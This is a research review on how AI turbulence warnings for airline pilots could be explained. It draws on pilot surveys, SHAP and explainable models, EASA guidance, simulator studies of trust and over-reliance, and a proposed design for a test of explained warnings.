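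These pilots worried more, however, that a system would add to their workload when a situation became too complex for it than about explanations. Zhang and colleagues were confident that a larger sample would have given similar results, but three of the four pilots were test pilots who had flown fighters, and only one had been an airline pilot. The interviews were also about cockpit AI in general. They suggest that an explanation is most useful when the pilot is surprised, but they can't show how many airline pilots would want one for a turbulence warning.

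### Weather instead of instructions

Pilots in the NCAR survey wanted information about the weather rather than decision support that told them what to do. Several made an exception for low-level windshear, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and for microbursts, strong downdrafts that spread out when they reach the ground. Either can leave a crew on approach with seconds to react, and an explanation would delay the response.

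A turbulence warning may leave the crew seconds or minutes to act. On Flight SQ321, 19 seconds passed between the first shaking and the violent drop, so the only useful message at that point would have been an order to sit down. An alert that arrives ten minutes ahead gives the crew time to compare altitudes and talk to the cabin. The same product could reasonably give an instruction in the first case and information in the second. Lindholm lists the choice between instructions and information as a subject for research.

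Pilots prefer raw weather information, but that does not prove they make better decisions with it. In the FAA research that Pokodner described, a risk assessment tool outperformed private pilots. Software can do the calculations and still show the weather behind the result. Lindholm's own proposals include a display that projects a hazard along the planned route and provides both details and decision support.

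The same pilots who wanted reasons also complained of too much information. Lindholm quotes one who had no time to operate an app, manage its map layers and work out complicated displays. Another said it was too easy to remove the weather from the map by mistake while switching other layers on. Adding every available reason to a warning would give pilots even more to take in, so a designer has to decide which questions to answer.

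### Seven questions about a warning

Each of the questions below helps with a different part of the crew's decision.

| Question | Action it helps with most | How the answer helps |
|---|---|---|
| What was observed, and by which aircraft? | Seating the cabin | A measurement from a similar aircraft ahead is a close guide to the coming ride |
| How old is the information? | Changing route | A storm may have moved or grown since |
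| What is causing the turbulence? | Choosing between a new altitude and a new route | Clear-air layers are often thin, while storms can be too tall to fly over |
| Where does it begin and end? | Seating the cabin and changing altitude | The distance gives the time left, and the top and bottom show how far to climb or descend |
| How sure is the system? | Changing altitude or route | A costly action needs a higher probability than a cheap one |
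| Why this altitude and not another? | Changing altitude | Moving helps only if the new altitude is likely to be smoother |
| What has changed since the last message? | Reversing an earlier decision | The crew may be able to resume service or cancel a detour |

Pilots ask most clearly to be told where the rough air begins and ends. Pilots in the NCAR survey wanted a three-dimensional picture that would show at once whether to climb or descend. They also asked for the vertical extent of hazards and for weather drawn along their route. This fits Lindholm's account that crews mostly respond to turbulence by warning the cabin or changing altitude, because turbulence away from storms is hard to pinpoint and fly around.

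There is also good evidence that pilots want to know what other aircraft have measured and when. They said unprocessed EDR readings would be useful if the display showed them as soon as nearby aircraft reported them. About 30% of the pilots wanted better forecasts, and their most common request was for more frequent turbulence updates. One pilot described trying to make decisions from a picture that was hours old and didn't match the radar. Lindholm concludes that a time stamp is necessary but not enough, because pilots also want to see how the weather has been moving and where it is likely to go.

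Crews already use the radio to compare altitudes. One pilot wrote that the "party line" was most useful for working out which altitudes had better rides. If a warning covers only the present altitude, the crew has to ask other flights or the controller about the others. Including the comparison would also show why a system preferred one option to another, which a pilot in Zhang and colleagues' interviews wanted to know.

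The evidence is less direct on whether pilots want to be told what has changed since the last message. Pilots asked for weather trends, including movement, growth and decay. But a warning can also change because an aircraft has sent a new report or an old report has expired. If a red patch disappears because a report expired, the air may be as rough as before. A crew deciding whether to let the attendants stand up needs to know why the warning changed, but nobody Lindholm quotes asks for that.

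Lindholm also suggests that very frequent updates could be counterproductive, since each may favour a different decision. A message that states only what has changed would help.

The survey had no question about how certain a forecast is. The three airline pilots in the FAA's 2019 focus groups wanted probability shown with severity, but did not want to choose between the underlying models. One pilot interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said a captain can talk to a young co-pilot to learn what to expect, and asked how an AI system could show the crew how good it is. This is little evidence that pilots want to know how certain a forecast is, but the information is still valuable because it can determine whether a change of altitude is worthwhile.

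The evidence that pilots want to know the cause of the turbulence is the weakest. None of the pilots quoted in the survey report asks for it. They may already infer it from the radar, the terrain and the view outside, or they may not expect software to identify it. Yet the cause affects what the crew should do and how long an old warning stays useful. It may also be easy to provide, because GTG already estimates each kind of turbulence separately and the software could label each patch with the estimate that produced it.

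### Explanations for developers and meteorologists

Researchers who work on explainable turbulence models usually answer a different question, which is how each input affected the model's output. A common method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and the prediction in hand among the inputs:

prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ + …

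Each φ is the contribution of one input. SHAP calculates it by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change this input makes.

An invented model has two inputs, wind shear and location, and predicts a 10% chance of turbulence on average. For one flight, the prediction rises to 30% with shear alone, 20% with location alone and 60% with both. Shear adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 30 points. Location adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its contribution is 20. Together, the contributions equal the 50-point rise from 10% to 60%.

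Averaging the sizes of such contributions over many predictions ranks the inputs by influence. *SPE-SHAP* describes a machine-learning model of turbulence triggered by wind shear. The model detected about 70% of significant turbulence and wrongly flagged about 25% of the other cases. SHAP ranked the altitude, strength and cause of the shear as the most influential inputs.

Developers can use such a ranking to find faults. For example, a developer who sees how heavily Gökdeniz and Ülkü's model relied on location could test it in a region that was not in its training data. But a pilot who learns that longitude added 20 points to a warning can't act on that, because it describes how the model works rather than what is happening in the air.

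Some models are simple enough to explain without SHAP. *Explainable Learning Framework for the Assessment and Prediction* (2025) uses an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a surface for each important pair of inputs:

score = β₀ + f₁(altitude) + f₂(strength) + … + f₁₂(altitude, strength)

β₀ is a starting value. The model converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−score), so a score of 0 means 50%. The researchers trained and tested it on more than 6,800 pilot reports of wind shear near Hong Kong's airport from 2007 to 2023. About 17% of the reports involved significant turbulence. In the test, the model detected 266 of the 351 reports with significant turbulence and wrongly flagged about a third of the reports without it.

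The explanation consists of an importance ranking, curves and a coloured map of how altitude and shear strength combine. The curve for shear strength shows significant turbulence becoming more likely above 18 knots, less likely at around 28 to 30 knots and more likely again beyond 35. The study suggests that shear of intermediate strength may not always produce turbulence. But 84% of the reports were of shear between 15 and 20 knots, so the curve is based on few cases at higher values, and the dip could easily be chance. A developer needs to see the curve to notice this, but a pilot on approach would only want to know whether to expect significant turbulence.

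Even the model's probability would need conversion before a crew saw it. The training data held 818 significant cases and 3,967 others, and the researchers added artificial significant cases until the two groups were equal. This raised detection from 52 of the 351 test cases to 266, but it also made the model's probabilities too high, because significant turbulence is far less common than in the balanced data. An output of 50% means even odds in that data. Dividing those odds by 3,967/818, or 4.85, gives a true chance of about 17%. The correction is rough because the added cases are artificial, but displaying the uncorrected 50% would badly mislead the crew.

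Developers also need to know what kind of uncertainty a forecast has. Chrit and Majdi (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Wind and Turbulence Predictions for Advanced Air Mobility*, describe a neural network that predicts wind and turbulence over Chicago up to six hours ahead. They separate uncertainty due to randomness in the observations from uncertainty due to too little training data. More data would reduce only the second, so developers can use the distinction to decide where to collect it. A pilot deciding whether to descend needs the total uncertainty, though a notice that the training data included few similar cases would be a good reason to look for a pilot report.

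Meteorologists fall in between, since they use forecasts but have more time to examine them. Chitson, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating 'Trustworthy AI' Principles into Machine Learning for Aviation Weather Forecasting*, describe work at the Met Office, the UK's weather service, on detecting storm clouds near airfields. With radar alone, their model made 259 correct detections and 1,216 false alarms. Adding a forecast of the energy available to feed storms cut false alarms to 858 without changing the number of correct detections, so the share of alerts that were correct rose from about 18% to 23%. This comparison shows the benefit of the extra input more plainly than a SHAP ranking would. Pilots would benefit from having fewer false alarms without needing to know about the input.

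Chitson and colleagues give another reason for technical explanations. If a wrong forecast contributes to an accident or a near miss, someone has to be able to explain the error. Investigators can spend months on that and want the full record of inputs and outputs, but a crew in cruise has only minutes to interpret a warning.

### EASA's operational explainability

In the second issue of its AI concept paper, from March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes explanations that make a model understandable to developers and investigators from "operational explainability". This means giving users, such as pilots and controllers, understandable information about how a system reached its result.

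How much explanation EASA expects depends on what the system does. Level 1A covers systems that only improve the information a pilot sees, and EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit displays sufficient for them. Level 1B covers systems that support a decision, for example by proposing the best diversion or route, and these need explanations designed for the user. A map of predicted turbulence would probably fall in Level 1A, and an application that recommends a new altitude in Level 1B. This matches the pilots' comments fairly well, since they most wanted reasons when someone else had chosen the route.

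The 2024 guidance covers only machine learning, so a hand-weighted forecast such as GTG would probably fall outside it. Its main requirements for explanations are still useful for any warning:

- An explanation must be clear and unambiguous, and must help the user judge whether a proposed decision is appropriate.
- The amount of detail should depend on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system.
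- The designer should decide when the explanation appears, and the user should be able to ask for more.
- The explanation must be valid.
- The system should tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to respond.

EASA lists data sources among the things an explanation might contain. In its weather example, one pilot may need to know which source the other used, because sources differ in their values and reliability. Pilots in the NCAR survey described the same problem when two crew members favoured different applications.

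EASA advises short explanations when time is critical and allows longer ones when workload is low. In the most urgent cases, it sees no benefit in explaining until afterwards. It also counts training as a kind of explanation, since a pilot who has learned how a system works can often work out the reason for its output. For instance, an airline could teach crews which aircraft type its severity labels are based on instead of repeating it in every alert.

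EASA's advice on trust is more doubtful. It expects users to accept less detail when they trust a system and to want more when they don't. That may describe what users ask for, but a pilot who trusts a blank map too much is the one who most needs to know that no aircraft has reported from that area for an hour. The system should therefore show information about its limits whether or not the pilot asks for it.

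Even a short explanation has to be valid, meaning that it describes what actually produced the warning. This requirement is easy to overlook. For example, an application might label a patch of turbulence "jet stream" because the patch lies near one, when the warning came from a single pilot report beside a storm. The label sounds plausible and could lead the crew to climb when they should fly around the storm.

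Controllers have tried a system built on similar ideas. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, describe an assistant for the control tower at Alicante, Spain, that proposes the order in which aircraft should use the runway. They divided its information by how long it takes to absorb:

| Information | Reading time |
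|---|---|
| Overview of expected traffic | Under 5 seconds |
| Proposed change to the order and its immediate reason | Under 10 seconds |
| Data behind the change | Under 1 minute |
| Log of all changes, for review after the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

The assistant predicts landing times with XGBoost, which Gökdeniz and Ülkü also used for their best turbulence model. It doesn't show controllers how its inputs are weighted. The usual explanation is the phrase "Expected time to use the runway" and a time, plus the new order if two aircraft swap places. Controllers who need more can click to see the steps and data behind a change.

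In Venditti and colleagues' early sessions, controllers said that at busy times they might need only the recommendation and a brief reason. The researchers had tested only simple prototypes by then, so the sessions support the layout more than any benefit to decisions. The European Commission reports a similar view from someone involved in TAPAS, an EU project on explainable AI for air traffic control, who said that exhaustive explanations eventually become too complex to add value. Pilots probably have even less time to read, because flying, radio calls and the cabin all compete for their attention.

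EASA has since begun turning its guidance into rules. On November 10, 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

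On June 3, 2026, the agency also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper. EASA (2026) invited comments until August 12 and said that the new issue adds more AI techniques and more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. In a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposals. It also asked for explanations fit for "the safety and operational context" but set no format for a turbulence warning, so suppliers have to decide on the format themselves.

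### One alert, rewritten

The FAA tested a text alert for turbulence in 2015. The sample message for a flight at 40,000 feet ends "Moderate Turbulence ahead at JAN294021", which gives the location as a direction and distance from a radio beacon.

The alert gives the expected strength of the turbulence and one point where the crew can expect it, but not how many minutes away that point is. It does not show how thick or long the rough layer is, whether an aircraft measured it or a model predicted it, or how old the information is. It also leaves out the cause, the probability and the ride at other altitudes. The time in the message does not show how old the observation is, since a new message can carry old data. A crew could compare the alert with the previous one, but would not learn why it changed.

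The rewritten version below is an illustration with fictional values, and nobody has tested its wording. It assumes a ground speed of 480 knots. NM stands for nautical miles.

| When the crew sees it | Text |
|---|---|
| At once | Moderate turbulence in 7 min (56 NM), 39,000–41,000 ft. Light at 38,000 ft. |
| On request: observation and age | Boeing 737 measured EDR 0.27 at 40,000 ft, 9 min ago. |
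| On request: length | 30 NM along your route, about 4 min. |
| On request: cause | Clear-air turbulence, wind shear near jet stream. |
| On request: probability | Moderate or worse: 60% at 40,000 ft, 15% at 38,000 ft. |
| On request: change | New since last message. Added after the 737's report. |

A pilot can read the first line in about five seconds, and it covers the two easiest decisions. Based on timings from the NASA trials, seven minutes is enough for the expedited seating procedure but not the ordinary one, so the captain knows which to ask for. "Light at 38,000 ft" describes the weather and leaves the choice to the pilots, which pilots in the NCAR survey preferred. Pilots can read the probabilities on a second look because they matter more for the descent than for the cabin.

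The first line could also mislead, because "7 min" looks exact but a patch of clear-air turbulence can drift 25 nautical miles between updates. If it drifts towards the aircraft, the crew could reach it about three minutes early, so the earliest likely time would be a safer figure for seating the cabin. The supplier should print "60%" only if about six in ten such warnings have proved correct. Airlines could check this against automated EDR reports, and the supplier should leave that line out until they have.

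The software may also have no information about 38,000 feet. If the alert omits that altitude, a hurried pilot could assume the ride there is smooth. The message "No recent data at 38,000 ft" takes a second or two to read and gives the crew a reason to ask on the radio before descending.

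## What happened when pilots were given explanations

Pilots ask for the source of a warning, its age and the reasons behind it, but their requests don't show that this information would improve their decisions. Nobody appears to have published a study that gives some crews turbulence warnings with an explanation, gives others the same warnings without one, and compares what the crews do. Yiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence*, reviewed 175 studies and still recommended explainable AI as a subject for future work.

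The evidence therefore comes from related tasks. The closest study is a master's thesis, *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024), on a German Aerospace Center (DLR) system that monitors conditions along the route. One of the thesis's two simulated flights included advice about turbulence. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (Hentati, Letouze and colleagues) reports a trial of a rerouting assistant that considered turbulence among other factors. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) covers diversions to another airport. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) covers air traffic controllers rather than pilots.

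### Explanations and trust in the DLR study

The DLR system shows messages on a timeline of the flight ahead, and some messages include advice. Eighteen professional pilots, 13 of them first officers, used a prototype in a flat-panel simulator of an Airbus A320-family cockpit. They all had the timeline and a list of nearby airports. Nine of them could also open pages with details of each message and airport, including the source of the data and the system's confidence level. Ternus tried to match the two groups by age and attitude to AI.

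Each pilot thought aloud through two flights. On the first, from Dublin to Munich, the crosswind at Munich rose above the company's limit. On the second, from Madrid to Munich, snow threatened to close both of Munich's runways. Most pilots followed the turbulence advice on the second flight by changing altitude or speed. Some pilots without the extra pages wanted to ask air traffic control whether anyone had really recorded turbulence there. Two pilots said they would do nothing until they reached the altitude and met the turbulence.

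Those comments suggest that pilots who can't see the source of a warning will look for it elsewhere. But Ternus did not score the pilots' actions. The study used only questionnaires and comments, so it can show how explanations affected pilots' opinions of the system, but very little about how explanations affected their decisions. The table gives the average ratings after the first and second flights.

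| Rating | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Usability (0–100) | 75.3, then 77.2 | 73.3, then 76.1 |
| Trust, air traffic management questionnaire (seven-point scale) | 4.50, then 4.67 | 4.04, then 4.37 |
| Trust, general computer questionnaire (1–5) | 3.37, then 3.43 | 3.24, then 3.26 |
| Trust, questions based on EASA's guidelines (1–5) | 3.30, then 3.48 | 3.48, then 3.46 |
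| "Enough information to trust the system adequately" (1–5) | 3.11, then 3.78 | 2.67, then 2.67 |

Both groups' scores suggest they found the system fairly easy to use, given that the average usability score for products in general is about 68. Ternus found only one statistically significant difference in trust, in the last row after the second flight. Pairing each of the nine pilots who had explanations with each of the nine who didn't gives 81 pairs. The pilot with explanations gave the higher rating in 61.5 of them, counting ties as half.

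That result is borderline. In standard tables, a two-sided test on two groups of nine needs 64 of the 81 pairs to reach the usual 5% level, so whether the result is significant depends on how the test handles ties and whether it is one-sided. Both groups also rated about 40 statements in the trust questionnaires twice. If Ternus compared the groups on every rating, chance alone could produce about four significant differences.

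### What 18 pilots can show

The lack of a difference on the other trust scales is weak evidence too, because the groups were so small. For a comparison of two groups with n people in each, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × SD × √(2/n)

With nine pilots in each group, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was about 1.3 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much individual ratings spread around their average. On the air traffic management questionnaire, it was about one point, so the smallest detectable difference was about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. The difference after the first flight was 0.46 points, which would take about 70 pilots in each group to detect reliably.

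The uncertainty range around the 0.46-point difference runs from about half a point lower trust with explanations to 1.4 points higher. The study therefore rules out a very large effect on this measure, but explanations could still raise trust by a useful amount or lower it slightly.

Some pilots in the explanation group also hardly used the explanations. Several forgot that they could open a message for more detail. Two of them began doing so on the second flight, after a reminder, and then gave the information higher ratings for sufficiency. Airline crews could also forget if they have to tap a warning to see the reasons for it, particularly if they learned about the feature in a briefing months earlier.

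Pilots were much more positive about explanations in the interviews. Seven of the nine in each group wanted more explanatory detail than they had, including in the group that already had the extra pages. Pilots valued the data source most, and some asked for a link to the original report and a time stamp. They were unsure how to use the confidence level and said they would need experience with the system to judge it.

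*Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026), a later poster that probably describes the same comparison, concludes that more transparency doesn't necessarily raise trust but helps pilots assess whether their trust is appropriate. The ratings support only the narrower claim that pilots felt better informed. Ternus wrote the system's messages with help from experts, and none of the messages listed for the two flights was a planned error. The study therefore couldn't test whether pilots who found the information sufficient would still accept a wrong warning, as they could.

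### Diversion advice that left something out

Zhang and colleagues tested how pilots responded to flawed advice. They recruited 32 airline pilots, 30 of them first officers, who each flew alone in an A320 simulator. Software on a tablet compared nearby airports by runway, weather, fuel and flying time. Eight pilots used each of the software's four versions.

| Version | What it added to the airport table | Chose the flawed option without considering traffic | Time saved after an engine failure |
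|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | Up to three suggested airports, and coloured highlights on possible problems | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | The highlights, throughout the flight, with no suggestions | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | The highlights throughout the flight, and suggestions in an emergency | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The flawed option came up in a scenario where a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. The AI recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but took no account of the other flights to Hamburg, which would also divert to Hanover and fill the airport. Four pilots in an earlier focus group had raised this problem without prompting. The researchers had told every participant that the AI considered only what the table showed.

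Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations followed the software when it was wrong, which is called over-reliance. Only one of the eight pilots who used the plain table made the same mistake. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time in a one-sided test, so this is fairly good evidence that the recommendations did harm in this scenario.

The study is much weaker evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations. If the two versions were equally risky, a split of six to four or wider in the same direction would occur about 30% of the time. The six-to-three split between recommendations alone and both features together isn't conclusive either.

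The recommendations came with a partial explanation of each airport's ranking. Yellow and red highlights marked the criteria that the airport barely met or failed. But highlights can't show a factor that the software leaves out. The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of the traffic had both set the suggestions aside and worked out their own options.

A turbulence application could mislead a crew in the same way. Suppose it recommends 36,000 feet and shows a good forecast and a smooth report from another aircraft, but has no information about a storm growing below that altitude. Both reasons are true, but they make a bad recommendation more convincing.

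The highlights also caused a problem because the software marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, even though Berlin was a sound choice. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runway as unimportant or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they too considered the runway safe. A turbulence map that shows mild bumps in red could likewise lead crews to avoid a good altitude.

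### Why early support can save time

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to the direction in which pilots reason. Pilots who see a recommendation first tend to start from it and look for something wrong, while those who have been following the surrounding airports already have a plan and can use the recommendation to confirm or challenge that plan.

The clearest example was a passenger's heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe. Pilots who had both features had often already chosen Casablanca for an urgent diversion, and the software then confirmed their choice. They decided on average 82 seconds faster than pilots who had only the recommendation and needed to check it. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with so few pilots it could be due to chance.

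Advance planning helped less in the other scenarios. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and the aircraft had flown farther by the time they considered where to land. When Hamburg closed, pilots needed an airport convenient for the destination, but most had prepared for an urgent landing.

If the time saving carries over to turbulence, it would matter more there, because eighty-two seconds is about a fifth of a seven-minute warning. A crew that has followed the reports at nearby altitudes during the cruise might check an alert in moments, while a crew seeing the map for the first time has to learn the whole situation. The comparison is loose because diversions are rare and involve choosing among airports, and because in normal operations a second pilot would be there to point out what the first had missed.

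The pilots' questions during the sessions hint at what explanations should cover. Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked exactly what the software counted, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach. Four asked how it weighted the criteria, and only three asked why it gave a certain recommendation. For a turbulence warning, the matching questions would be which aircraft type "moderate" is based on and whether the time to the rough air accounts for the patch moving.

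### The case against explanations

An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive. In their review of earlier experiments, Zhang and colleagues report that explanations often led both experts and lay people to trust an AI system blindly. People often don't think hard about an explanation, so its mere presence can reassure them. In some experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance, but only under certain conditions.

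*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025), a follow-up paper, reviews experiments on systems that directly recommend a final answer. Participants became more over-reliant as they used such a system repeatedly, even when the researchers spread short sessions over a longer period. In two other studies, participants often relied on the advice appropriately when the decision was easy but became much more over-reliant when it was hard. People who don't know the answer themselves have little basis for rejecting the system's answer.

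This is a serious problem for clear-air turbulence, which pilots usually can't see. They may rely on an explanation most when they are least able to check it. But the experiments on repeated use and difficulty tested recommendations in general, so they don't show that adding a short explanation to a turbulence alert would make the problem worse.

A language model can add another kind of error by inventing the explanation or the advice. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested assistants with 23 pilots in simulations of past fatal accidents. They found that a simple assistant that alerted pilots early but sparingly could greatly improve safety, while a naive version could increase fatal accidents because its language model produced false information. A fluent explanation that cited nonexistent wind shear would be dangerous in the same way.

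Explanations also take time to read, and technical ones may not be worth the time. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) compared how people handled simplified alerts with and without SHAP explanations of a model's predictions. The experiments suggested that the explanations alone may not be very useful for that task. The participants weren't flying, so the result is only weak evidence about cockpits.

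However, speed alone is a poor measure of success. Hentati and colleagues took six airline pilots through simulated reroutings with three versions of an assistant. Pilots decided quickly with the version that often offered a single route, perhaps accepting it because it was offered. They took longer with two or three routes but compared them in more depth, and they rated the three-route version the most useful. The researchers did not measure whether the slower decisions were better, and six pilots are enough only to suggest ideas for a larger study.

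### Why designers' explanations often missed

Fennedy and colleagues argue that many explanations fail because researchers design them from intuition and ask users about them only at the end. Their examples come from air traffic control, where software detects that two aircraft may get too close to each other and proposes a solution.

One European project showed controllers a bare solution and two more detailed displays, one that coloured the possible solutions green or red and one that added a timeline and a less efficient alternative. Controllers preferred the bare solution. The same project used three methods, including SHAP, to show controllers which factors had contributed to a predicted take-off delay. The controllers disliked all three because the factors had little relevance to their work. Another project varied how much its software revealed about a solution and how closely the advice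 matched the controller's own approach. The closeness of the match affected the results, but the amount of explanation did not.

Despite these findings, controllers may still sometimes need explanations. But a controller who can see both aircraft and agrees with the proposed turn gains little from a diagram of how the software chose it. The diagram may also explain something the controller had no question about.

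In *Explanation of Machine-Learning Solutions in Air-Traffic Management*, an example closer to weather warnings, Xie, Pongsakornsathien and colleagues (2021) trained a model on accident and weather records to predict risk, then used SHAP and a similar method to show which factors drove its predictions. Fennedy and colleagues describe this as an early concept. As with SHAP rankings for turbulence, knowing the factors isn't enough for a controller to decide what to do.

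To find out what users need, Fennedy and colleagues started with the reasons a controller might want an explanation. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, in sessions of two to three and a half hours. They first asked the controllers how their instructors had explained things in training, and asked those who were now instructors how they explained things to trainees. They then described a busy sector in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude.

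The controllers considered 11 possible goals in that situation, such as checking safety, settling a disagreement with the system or learning from it. For each goal, they said whether they would accept the advice, whether they would need an explanation and what it should contain. They then sorted the goals into groups or ranked them by importance.

All eight participants wanted an explanation when they had to write a report, and seven wanted one when they had to justify a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the system or to understand why it treated two similar conflicts differently. Participants were less likely to want an explanation when they already agreed with the advice.

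Much of that need arises after the decision, which supports keeping the full record for later review. However, pilots may have different goals from controllers, and this method still collects opinions about an imagined system. It can help designers avoid explanations that nobody wants, but it doesn't show whether the explanations these eight controllers said they needed would improve their decisions.

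### Explanations that pilots can check

One way to address over-reliance is to give pilots evidence they can verify instead of an explanation of the model. DLR researchers have built their advisory system around this idea. *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) proposes showing pilots small pieces of information from the system's calculations, which they interpret using their own knowledge. *Operationalizing AI explainability using interpretability cues in the cockpit* (Würfel, Papenfuß and Wies, 2024) sets out four requirements for such cues, based on a study with airline pilots.

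A crew can use the radio to check a turbulence report such as "Boeing 737 measured EDR 0.27 at 40,000 ft, 9 min ago", but not a statement such as "Model confidence high". Zhang and colleagues report that confidence scores have repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on an AI system, but the scores have to be well calibrated, and a model can be wrong even when its score is high. Checking also takes effort, and pilots in DLR's early interviews worried that interpreting AI results could demand too much of them.

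Software can also show the evidence for and against each option and leave the conclusion to the pilot. Zhang and colleagues credit a version of this approach, called evaluative AI, to the researcher Tim Miller. A crew at 40,000 feet might see something like this invented comparison:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 40,000 ft | The rough patch is only about 4 minutes long | A Boeing 737 measured moderate turbulence 9 minutes ago |
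| Descend to 38,000 ft | The forecast shows light turbulence | No aircraft has reported from there in the past hour |

A simple recommendation to descend would leave out the table's last entry. Such a table would have helped with Hanover only if the designers had known to include traffic. A permanent note on what the software doesn't consider might help with such gaps, but Zhang and colleagues had told their pilots this in general terms, and six of eight still accepted the flawed recommendation.

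Another method is to make pilots choose before they see the advice. This has reduced over-reliance in experiments, but users dislike it, and it gives them no help while they are thinking. A pilot in Zhang and colleagues' study compared it to a captain who asks for the first officer's view before giving an opinion. The method could suit a choice of altitude half an hour ahead, but it would work poorly for an urgent warning to sit down.

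Training before the flight can replace some of the explanations shown in the cockpit. In the DLR study, six of the 18 pilots wanted each message to explain why it counted as information, a notification or a warning. Eight did not and four were unsure, and Ternus recommended covering this in the manual and in training. Nine of Zhang and colleagues' pilots said continuous support would help them get to know the system and keep track of their surroundings before an emergency. But over-reliance can grow with practice, so crews should also practise with convincing warnings that turn out to be wrong. No study has compared such training with explanations shown in flight.

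### What a sound test would measure

A test of explained turbulence warnings should give two-pilot airline crews both true and false warnings in a simulator, with and without the explanation. It should measure how often crews respond correctly to each kind, how long they take and how much work responding takes. The invented figures below show why the test needs both kinds of warning. Here, acting means changing altitude.

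| Version | Crews that act on true warnings | Crews that act on false warnings | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 0.51 |
| Explanation A | 80% | 60% | 0.59 |
| Explanation B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |

A test with only true warnings would rate the two explanations as equally good. But explanation A mostly makes crews follow every warning more often, while explanation B helps them tell good warnings from bad. Psychologists measure that ability with d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

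d′ = z(share acting on true warnings) − z(share acting on false warnings)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A d′ of 0 means crews can't tell true warnings from false ones at all.

The false warnings need a clue that a careful crew could find, such as an old report or one from a different altitude. Otherwise the test would penalize crews for believing warnings they had no way to know were false. Experienced captains and dispatchers should also agree in advance on the correct response to each warning, based on the information the crew will have.

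Researchers should measure the time from the alert to the pilots' decision and to the moment the last flight attendant is seated. Pilots who pick the right altitude after four minutes of reading may have left the cabin crew too little time. To measure workload, researchers could combine the pilots' own ratings with records of missed radio calls and of where the pilots looked. Another group should see uninformative text of the same length as the explanation, since people may trust a warning more simply because text accompanies it.

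A recent European study used several of these measures. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, 21 commercial pilots flew three phases of flight in a simulator in autumn 2025, flying each phase once with an AI assistant and once without. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions and assessed their workload and situation awareness. They were still analysing the data when CORDIS described the study. Because the study compared flights with and without the assistant, it can't isolate the effect of an explanation.

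A proper test would need far more crews than any of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct responses from 60% to 80%, researchers need about 80 independent decisions with each version. But if each crew faces four true and four false warnings, its decisions will resemble one another. Assuming a modest correlation of 0.2 between them, researchers would need about 125 decisions for each kind of warning, or 32 crews, with each version.

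Comparing two versions would therefore take 128 pilots. Zhang and colleagues paid 150 euros per pilot for a 90-minute session and described recruitment as difficult. An airline could run the comparison more easily because its crews already return to the simulator for regular training. About 320 sessions with one warning each would be enough.
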